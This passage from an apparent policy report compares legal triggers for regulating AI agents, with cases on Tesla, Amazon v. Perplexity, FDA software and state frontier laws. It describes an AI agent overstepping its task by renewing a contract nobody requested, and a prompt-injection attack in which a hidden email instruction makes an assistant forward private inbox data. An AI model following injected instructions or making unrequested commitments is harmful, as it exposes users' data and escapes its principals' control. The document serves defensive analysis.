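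The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human reviewer. If a recruiter approves nearly all of a hiring assistant's rankings, a court could treat the ranking as the decision. Frequent disagreement with the assistant would be better evidence that the recruiter decides.

### Tesla's two descriptions

Engineers classify driving software using the standards body SAE's levels, which run from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. From Level 3, the software does all the driving while it is switched on. California's rules for autonomous vehicles apply from Level 3 up, and they require manufacturers to get a permit before testing on public roads and to report collisions.

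The SAE level of a driving feature reflects what the manufacturer designed it to do, and the standard contains no test for determining the level. A car that could drive for hours without help is still at Level 2 if its maker intends a driver to supervise it. The level thus combines the maker's stated design with the human's role.

Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020 that its software for city streets was at Level 2 and would stay there after general release. Tesla therefore did not need a permit for the software. But it sold the software to customers as "Full Self-Driving Capability", at one point for $15,000, and its website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

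In January 2022 the department told a state senator that it was reconsidering its view of the classification. But in July 2022 it challenged Tesla's advertising instead, accusing the company of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". It sought penalties that could include the loss of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. Tesla answered that the department had known about the names for years, that the company told drivers to supervise the software, and that the names were protected speech.

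Before the outcome was known, California passed a law that forbids companies to name or market a partial automation feature in a way that suggests the car drives itself. The law took effect in 2023. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" in 2024.

In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had been deceptive. The judge had proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend sales. Tesla also sued the department that month to overturn the finding.

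Relabelling usually makes a product sound less capable than it is, but Tesla's name for its software made it sound more capable than its legal category implied. The department's remedy made the name fit the category better, but the software stayed at Level 2 and still needed no permit.

A new name also does little if drivers stop paying attention, which is the main danger of a system that depends on supervision. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the federal road safety agency concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a woman beside a parked car. The driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for his phone. The jury held him mostly responsible and Tesla one-third responsible, which suggests that ordinary people do not think a driver's duty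 to supervise puts all the blame on the driver.

### A shopper or an automated visitor?

The start-up Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon wants such agents to identify themselves and to stay out of its store if Amazon refuses them access. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions. On this view, the assistant may buy batteries on Amazon if its user may.

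Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant. Amazon says it then put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that Perplexity released an update that got past it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently".

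Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that a district court temporarily banned the assistant from the store in March. About a week later, an appeals court suspended the ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

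The outcome of the appeal depended on how the assistant works. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's description. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests a page from Amazon. Once the page is on the screen, the assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers choose the next step, such as where to click, and send back an instruction. The assistant carries it out in the user's browser, which is the only part of the system that contacts Amazon.

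Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper. At the June hearing, Stockopedia reported, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps the user gives Perplexity a key, and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy".

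The judges ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026 without choosing between these comparisons. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read as meaning a person. The court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon, because the assistant is only a tool and Perplexity sends instructions to the user's browser without entering Amazon's servers. It also applied the principle that unclear criminal laws should favour the defendant, and worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary shoppers.

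Earlier cases supported both sides. In *Power Ventures*, the same appeals court had held a company liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook, but it simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers. In *BrandTotal*, a district court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that collected data already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant is more active than that extension, but the appeals court thought it more important that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

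A dispute about an agent's role has ended, for now, in a ruling about its architecture. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, the assistant could make the same purchases for the same customers, but the result might be different. WSGR Data Advisor advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit, which would not change what the agent does in the store.

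The ruling also did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left other claims open. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as better than the one it replaced. In comments on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the decision means for users, since a website that cannot sue the developer may sue them. He also expects courts to examine how much a developer helps, and to hold the developer responsible once its help crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line".

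Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against harmful agents (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case has gone back to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

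This accusation exposes a weakness in the court's test. The ruling depends on which computers exchange data, and the developer knows the most about that. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's expert had conceded there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". If new evidence revealed such requests, the main reason for the ruling would no longer apply.

Amazon now relies more on contract law. On 20 September it began to block Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and told Muse's users that an "unauthorized AI agent" violates the conditions they had accepted. These conditions apply wherever the agent runs. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which must respect a restaurant's wish not to take part. But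 restaurants seldom run their own delivery apps, while Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, so Amazon's rules keep out competitors, though they may also protect customers.

### Advice that a doctor can check

American law draws a line between medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and software that only helps a professional to think. Congress drew it in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

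- It does not analyse medical images, signals from a test device or similar patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

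A program that suggests three antibiotics and shows the guideline and test results behind each would normally meet all four conditions. A program that looks for tumours on a scan fails the first condition, however well it shows the basis for its results. An alarm that prompts a nurse to act within minutes probably fails the fourth, because she has no time to check the basis for it.

Congress has not changed these conditions, but the FDA has changed how it interprets them. Its 2022 guidance generally treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. Developers objected that sometimes only one treatment makes sense, and that adding worse options helps nobody. In new guidance in January 2026, the FDA said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the other conditions hold. The software may still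 legally be a device, so its developer relies on an enforcement policy that a later administration could withdraw without asking Congress.

General-purpose language models fit this scheme badly because they can answer both a doctor's question about a guideline and a relative's question about a heart attack. In 2025, Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania and two co-authors tested whether instructions could keep such models' answers within what the FDA leaves unregulated. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria, told them to stay within these, and described various medical situations. Both models complied on preventive care. In emergencies, however, every GPT-4 answer and about half of Llama 3's gave the kind of specific, urgent direction that the FDA would expect from a device.

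Both models are now old, and the researchers judged the answers by the 2022 guidance, which was stricter in some respects. They did not study whether doctors would follow the advice. The advice was not necessarily bad, since a model that said nothing specific about a cardiac arrest could be more dangerous. But the experiment shows that a model can move into a regulated category mid-conversation, despite an instruction to stay out.

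This mostly changes nothing under American law, because whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use. A company that sells a general assistant and disclaims medical use has not necessarily made a device, even if the assistant tells a bystander which drug to give. A hospital that sets up the same model to advise its emergency staff has a much clearer medical purpose. Like the EU's test of intended purpose, the device category therefore works better for specialised products than for general ones.

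### Which categories lasted?

| Dispute | What decides the category now | What changed | Who bore the cost of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of AI | How developers built the system | The legislature dropped its list, and the Commission added exclusions | Firms with simple statistical software |
| SCHUFA | How strongly the lender relies on the score | The law's wording stayed, but a court extended its reach | Loan applicants, then credit bureaus |
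| Tesla | The maker's design and the driver's duty to supervise | The category stayed, but the product's name changed | Drivers and other road users, then Tesla |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Which company's computers contact the website | The law's wording stayed, and a court read it narrowly | Amazon, and possibly Perplexity's users |
| Medical software | Intended use, and whether a professional can check the advice | The statute stayed, but the FDA rewrote its guidance | Developers, and patients who receive unchecked advice |

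Broad words in statutes lasted longer than detailed lists and guidance. "Decision" in the GDPR, "accesses" in the hacking law and the four conditions in the Cures Act all survived products their drafters had not foreseen. The EU abandoned its list of techniques before the AI Act passed, and the FDA replaced its guidance after little more than three years. This partly supports Casey and Lemley's advice to regulate verbs, since "decide" and "access" are verbs. However, judges still had to work out who was deciding and who was accessing, and in Perplexity's case they did so by studying how the product was built.

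A category can also last because it requires little of the firms it covers. Level 2 has remained stable partly because a manufacturer can place a system in it by requiring the driver to pay attention. The Tesla dispute led to changes in the wording of advertisements, but not to a test of whether the category still matched the risk.

Broad wording leaves the details to courts and agencies, which are slow. About three and a half years passed between the Hessian authority's refusal to act against SCHUFA and the Court of Justice's ruling, and almost as long between California's accusation against Tesla and its decision against the company. The effect of the uncertainty depended on what firms could do in the meantime. SCHUFA went on supplying scores without having to justify them as decisions, and Tesla went on selling its software under the disputed names. Perplexity was under an order to stay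 out of Amazon's store for only about a week.

Legislatures can shift this burden from applicants, patients and road users to developers by reversing the burden of proof, but this would delay some useful products. Large companies can bear such a burden more easily than most of the people affected. Amazon, for example, could ask a court for an immediate order against Perplexity, but OQ had already been refused a loan when she began asking how SCHUFA had scored her.

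## Should controls depend on what an agent can reach, or on who builds it?

A control can depend directly on an agent's access, which means the data, tools and powers it holds. Access is separate from the agent's design, job and conduct. Amazon's complaint against Perplexity was largely about access, because Amazon wanted to decide whether a shopping agent could enter its store. A control can also depend on the developer, so that the largest AI companies have extra duties whatever they build.

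### The Rule of Two

A simple access rule comes from a security guide for developers, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It responds to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Meta considers this an unsolved weakness of all language models. Until developers can reliably detect such attacks, the rule allows an agent at most two of these three properties in one session:

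- A: it processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must not work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

Meta's main example is an assistant that manages a user's email. It reads messages from anyone, can search the whole inbox and can send replies, so it has all three properties. An attacker sends it a spam email with an instruction to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them, and the assistant does so.

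Each property enables one step of this attack, so removing any one of them stops it. If the assistant reads only email from trusted senders, it never receives the attacker's instruction. If it works in a test environment without real data, the attacker has nothing to steal, but the assistant is then of little use for managing an inbox. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or the user checks each draft, the data doesn't reach the attacker. Meta applies the same reasoning to three other agents.

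| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the developer restricts the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Searches the web (A) and knows the user's private details (B) | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | Reads any page (A) and fills in forms (C) | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
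| Internal coding agent | Reaches live company systems (B) and changes them (C) | A filter admits material only from approved authors |

An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session. For example, it could search the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. A malicious instruction from the web might still influence it, but it could not send the files anywhere.

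The hiring assistant has all three properties, since strangers write the CVs, the files contain personal data and the assistant emails candidates. An employer that didn't want to approve every email could split the work. The assistant would read one CV per session, without access to other files or email, and return a score from 0 to 100. Ordinary software would then send one of two standard letters. An applicant who hid an instruction in a CV could no longer obtain the other applicants' files, but could still tell the assistant to return a score of 100.

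The programmer Simon Willison, whose idea of a "lethal trifecta" helped inspire the rule, makes a related objection in *New prompt injection papers*. The rule treats it as safe to combine untrusted input with the power to change things, but Willison points out that this pair can do harm even without private data. An attacker might use the web research assistant to post abuse on hundreds of sites. He adds that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. Meta says the rule protects against the worst results of prompt injection but does not prevent spam or an agent's own mistakes.

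Human approval is also a weak fallback. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without thinking. Willison cites a controlled study with 1,053 developers in which human reviewers caught 13.6 percent of harmful actions and an automated check caught 89 percent.

### Access as a legal trigger

Meta's rule is advice, but a law could use access in the same way. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators should look to an agent's tools, permissions and interfaces. They call the EU's AI Act "artifact-centric" because it attaches duties to a model or system, so an agent can be given new tools without triggering new duties. They also want regulators to use the laws that already govern an agent's surroundings, such as contract law, tort law and financial regulation. They leave the details to future work and have not yet proposed a specific rule.

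A rule would need some measure of access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before someone else has to make an independent decision. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to $500 without approval, and the agent can make 200 payments a day. It could spend $100,000 in a day, even though each payment is small. A legislature could adapt this measure by requiring insurance or closer supervision above a certain total.

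A trigger based on what an agent can reach would be hard to escape by relabelling, because a new name does not change the agent's access. A developer who removes a permission usually removes some of the risk too. The trigger would also cover changes to the wrapper that other triggers miss, such as giving the retailer's agent write access to the personnel database.

The boundaries are less clear than they look, however. A colleague's email may quote text from a stranger, and a company's own database may contain comments that customers wrote. A developer could also split the work between two agents. One would read strangers' emails and write summaries, and the other, which could access the inbox and send messages, would read only the summaries. Neither agent appears to have all three properties, but a malicious instruction could pass from one to the other in a summary. The regulator would therefore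 have to treat anything derived from untrusted text as untrusted.

The Rule of Two would cover too many agents if it were a law. An assistant that sorts one person's newsletters and answers a few of them has the same three properties as an agent that handles a bank's correspondence. A legislature would probably also have to consider how much harm an agent's access makes possible.

### Harm with ordinary permissions

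Limits on access reduce the worst harm an agent can do, but an agent with enough access to do a useful job can usually do that job badly. When Claude ran Anthropic's vending machine, it lost money through its pricing and discounts, which were both part of its job. A hiring assistant that is only allowed to score applicants can still score them unfairly.

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. It tries to pay for a renewal so that its work can continue. The company using the agent has approved the vendor, and the amount is within the agent's spending limit. But the renewal is a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to make. A human clerk would recognise the new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop because its rules did not cover the case.

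OpenAI's solution is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require separate approval for new commitments. A control based on what the agent can access then also depends partly on the agent's role.

Approval also cannot undo harm that has already happened. If an agent reads customers' confidential records to draft a reply, a person can block the reply, but the agent has already read the records. OpenAI therefore advises companies to limit both what an agent may read and what it may send.

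### Permissions that grow

Companies often add permissions one at a time. Suppose an office assistant gets access to internal files in January, permission to email outsiders in March and a web search tool in June. The search tool completes the dangerous combination, even though it may look the most harmless of the three. If each manager checks only the new tool, nobody will notice the combination. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs of tools and 120 groups of three.

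Software can do some of this checking. Meta suggests labeling each tool with which of the three properties it involves, so that the wrapper can block an action or ask for approval when an agent would have all three. OpenAI wants sensitive actions to require new authorization, and recommends credentials that expire quickly, so that an agent's reach doesn't expand unnoticed.

A company's administrator controls the agent's permissions and so can enforce these rules. An outside regulator would find this harder, since an inspection shows only what the agent could reach that day. A list of tools can also be misleading, because a single tool that runs commands may give the agent access to everything on the computer. OpenClaw users grant this kind of access on their own machines, where there may be no administrator.

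### Covering the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base controls on the company. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research that counts is work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks. They say a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

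Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers to explain why. American law regulates medicines mainly product by product. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a drug maker's later actions do not normally make the pills it has already shipped more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so the law largely regulates banks as institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the leading AI developers are more like banks. For example, if a developer used a model with harmful aims to train other models or monitor its cybersecurity, one failure could affect everything the company makes.

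The comparison works well for a model that a company runs on its own computers and updates often, but it is less convincing for an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded the model, its developer can't recall or repair their copies, and a later failure at the company doesn't change those copies. Users can make the model more dangerous by giving it tools, and supervising the developer would not prevent that.

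A trigger based on the developer is also more practical because the law need not define a "new model." If every new model requires a safety report, someone has to decide whether a fine-tuned model or an old model in a new wrapper counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals and whenever it makes a decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm.

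The trigger also covers models that could be dangerous together. A developer might have a powerful agent that lacks useful knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it, and neither might meet a threshold for models. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and that this group changes more slowly than the models do. A high spending threshold would therefore be easier for legislators to keep up to date, and would spare small companies.

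A company might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing $1.5 billion of research among ten subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already handle this in other fields, for example with banking law's tests for companies under common control. They expect such attempts to be obvious because so few firms are involved. They are probably right about subsidiaries, but accounting categories may be harder to police. A firm that spent $1.1 billion on research could label $200 million of it as customer support or product design, and the regulator would need to know the work in detail to dispute that.

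### California and New York

Two American states now base rules partly on a developer's size, but both also keep a compute threshold. California's SB 53, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law in September 2025. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including the revenue of companies under common control.

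Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally.

New York's RAISE Act began with a different test. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version considered only spending on computing, and covered companies that spent over $100 million in total, including over $5 million on one frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*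 (2026), she signed amendments in March 2026 that bring the act into line with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended act, published by the New York State Senate, has the same thresholds for compute and revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendments removed a clause that covered models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation. A small model made this way may have much of the original's ability and still fall outside the law.

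Both laws use compute to decide whether a company has any duties and revenue to decide how many. Gardhouse and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the laws as moving the trigger from the technology to the developer. The results can differ considerably from those of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, as these invented companies show.

| Company | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
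|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue that spends $2 billion on research and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Basic duties only |
| Laboratory that spends $1.2 billion, but whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 operations | Covered | Not covered |
| Retailer with $20 billion in revenue that spends $600 million and trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Not covered | All duties |
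| Small firm that builds a hiring agent on a rented model | Not covered | Not covered |

Revenue is easier to check than research spending because companies already calculate it for other purposes. But it is a poor guide to danger when a start-up can raise billions before it sells anything. The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. It raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during discussion, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

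The committee also records that the legislature removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the California Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The department invited public comments until June 2026. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered and whether developers can tell if they are covered before they start training.

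### Small firms and open-source projects

A developer's size is a poor proxy for risk if small companies can build dangerous agents. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) summarises a report for California's governor that cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, because they "may inadvertently ignore key players". The report said training compute might be the most attractive option. The Institute for Law & AI agreed that compute, combined with other measures, was preferable for now.

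One programmer released the agent OpenClaw, and neither the $1 billion threshold nor the two state laws would have applied to him. Gardhouse and colleagues also object that the state laws do not cover developers like him, or smaller organisations that deploy agents made by others.

The problem could also get worse as costs fall. Suppose it costs $1 billion today to develop a model with a certain dangerous ability, and the cost halves every year. After five years it would cost about $31 million. A fixed $1 billion threshold would still cover the companies at the frontier, but would miss many others able to build a model with that same ability.

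Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about subsidiaries. They reply that their trigger is not meant to be the only one, and that the most advanced developers would still create distinctive risks even if dangerous abilities had spread widely. For the remaining risks, they admit they "do not have any very good answer". They argue that strict limits on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

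California's legislature similarly conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The reply is a good defence of extra duties for the largest developers, but it helps little with ordinary agents. Small firms can build these agents on rented models, and the agents can treat applicants unfairly or lose a customer's money without any frontier breakthrough. For open models, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests looking at distributors as well as developers. Websites that host models could report download counts, and companies that run models for others could report user numbers. A regulator would then learn which open models are widely used, even if their developers did not know.

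### Registering agents

All of these controls require someone to identify which agent did something and who is responsible for it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that governments register agents, much as they register companies. A company that does business in an American state has to file its name, an address and the name of someone who will accept legal papers. A supplier with an unpaid bill can therefore sue the company without tracking down its shareholders.

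Hadfield expects a similar need once agents work for days on their own. An agent told to build an online shop might order stock, rent a warehouse and hire people. If it breaks a contract with a supplier, the supplier may not know who it was acting for. Registration would publicly link the agent to a person or company that a court could hold responsible. Hadfield also thinks there is a reasonable chance that legislatures will eventually let agents own property and be sued in their own name, which would make a public record even more necessary.

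Businesses would do much of the enforcement, because they would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. If an agent broke the rules, the government could revoke its registration, and law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this a kind of "off-switch", although it shuts off the agent's economic value and not the software.

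In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a separate register for the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large a model was, what data they used, how they had tested it and what risks they knew about, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. The proposed threshold was just above the size of GPT-4. Hadfield defends it as marking the limit of the government's knowledge rather than the start of danger. An imprecise threshold matters less for a register than for a ban.

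From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The unpaid supplier could learn from the list which company made the model, but not whose agent placed the order.

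A register of agents could support any kind of trigger. It could record an agent's job, its permissions or the maker of its model, and regulators could link reports of bad conduct to its entry. But lawmakers would still have to decide which software counts as an agent, and whether an employer that runs 200 copies of a hiring assistant has one agent to register or 200.

Revoking a registration would also not stop an agent from deleting its owner's files, because the agent can do that without dealing with any other business. And a business can check an agent's registration only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. Perplexity's assistant acts through the user's browser, so a shop might not be able to tell it from the user unless the law required the assistant to identify itself.

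## How do rules written for agents combine triggers?

China's government and a US senator both want registers of agents as part of wider rules for agents. Singapore has published guidance on agents, and the American standards agency NIST has been drafting security controls for them. All four define agents loosely, if at all, and rely on other facts, such as the agent's sector or permissions, to decide what anyone has to do.

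### China starts with the sector

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued the *Implementation Opinions* on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the document's definition of agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

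Read strictly, this wording requires all five abilities, so it might not cover an agent that stores nothing between tasks. The Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside its own translation, also joins the five with "and". A follow-up document issued in July by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026) refers to capabilities "such as" these, which would cover an agent that lacks one of them.

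The wording matters less than it would in a ban, because a system takes on few duties just by being an agent. The Opinions sort agents by where they are used and how large their effects could be. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's own regulator decide which uses to permit. They can require companies to file details of an agent, test it and recall it. In entertainment and office work, companies mostly assess themselves, report information and follow the rules of platforms and industry bodies. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) counts 19 priority scenarios, including energy, healthcare, the courts, education and banking.

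The main trigger in China's rules is the agent's role, as in the EU's high-risk test. But the EU starts from the use the provider intends, while in China's sensitive sectors the authorities decide which uses are permitted. A hiring assistant is high-risk in the EU, but a Chinese regulator could plausibly regard it as office software.

This trigger doesn't match the regulator's stated reasons for acting. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed risks such as privacy leaks and unauthorised actions to agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions, which are features of their design and access. An office agent that can open every file on a company's network has more access than a hospital agent that books appointments, yet it would probably face lighter rules.

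The Opinions partly fix this elsewhere by dividing decisions in every sector into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. The hiring assistant might choose interview times alone, need authorisation to send rejections, and leave job offers to the employer. The Opinions don't specify which decisions belong in which class. They give the final say to the user, who here is the employer, not the applicant.

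The Opinions are a policy document, not a statute, and leave most of the detail to later rules. Many of their instructions are to "study" or "explore" ideas such as a platform where agents would have digital identities and declare their capabilities. China has since filled in some of the detail. In June it published its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them "digital ID cards", according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). In September the government issued version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework, and *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026) discusses what it means for agents.

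Companies have also begun the self-regulation that the Opinions asked for. Led by a research institute of the industry ministry, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a convention on agents on 4 November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures. Some concern security and users' rights, but the convention is also partly a plan for growth, since one measure is to deploy agents faster in traditional industries.

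A binding Chinese rule with a narrower trigger had a quicker effect. The rule, which covers AI services that interact in a humanlike way, came into force on 15 July. Ten days earlier, Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable customised agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps. The companies moved out of the rule's scope by removing a feature rather than relabelling it, though this may have removed harmless agents along with risky ones.

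Chinese courts use another combination of triggers. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if at fault. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers relative to users. The standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as a robot. An agent's design can therefore affect liability even where its sector brings no special duties.

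### Singapore leaves the decision to the organisation

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the authority updated it on 20 May with case studies and advice on systems of several agents, agents from other companies, and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* paraphrases the framework's scope as systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions to reach goals set by users.

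The framework has four parts. An organisation should assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help people use it responsibly. The assessment covers the field the agent works in, the data and systems it can reach, whether its actions can be reversed, and how much autonomy it has. It therefore covers role, access and architecture together, but no combination of answers creates a legal duty.

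An employer could use the framework to decide how much freedom to give the hiring assistant. Interviews are easy to reschedule, so the assistant might book them without approval. A rejection is harder to reverse, because the applicant may have accepted another job by the time anyone notices the mistake, so the employer might require a recruiter to approve each rejection.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes IMDA's framework as guidance on deploying agents responsibly. Because no one gains or loses a legal exemption under the framework, a developer has little reason to relabel a product. The framework can also change without a vote in parliament, and it did after four months. But an employer that wrongly concludes its assistant is low-risk breaks no rule in the framework. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic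 AI Updated with Case Studies* notes that the framework emphasizes that humans are ultimately accountable, though an applicant seeking compensation would need a basis in some other law.

### A category that firms want to join

Senator Mark Warner published a draft of his AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill is meant to let consumers use agents to shop and manage their accounts on large platforms. Tech Policy Press calls it the first draft federal law to deal with the power of agentic AI.

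The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) covers "custodial user agents", software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The definition depends on whose authority the software has and which platforms it deals with. It doesn't mention a model, planning or a loop, so a simple script that reorders printer ink every month might qualify.

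The platform's size is a second trigger. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. A large platform must give users' agents access on the same terms as users, and it may not favour its own agents.

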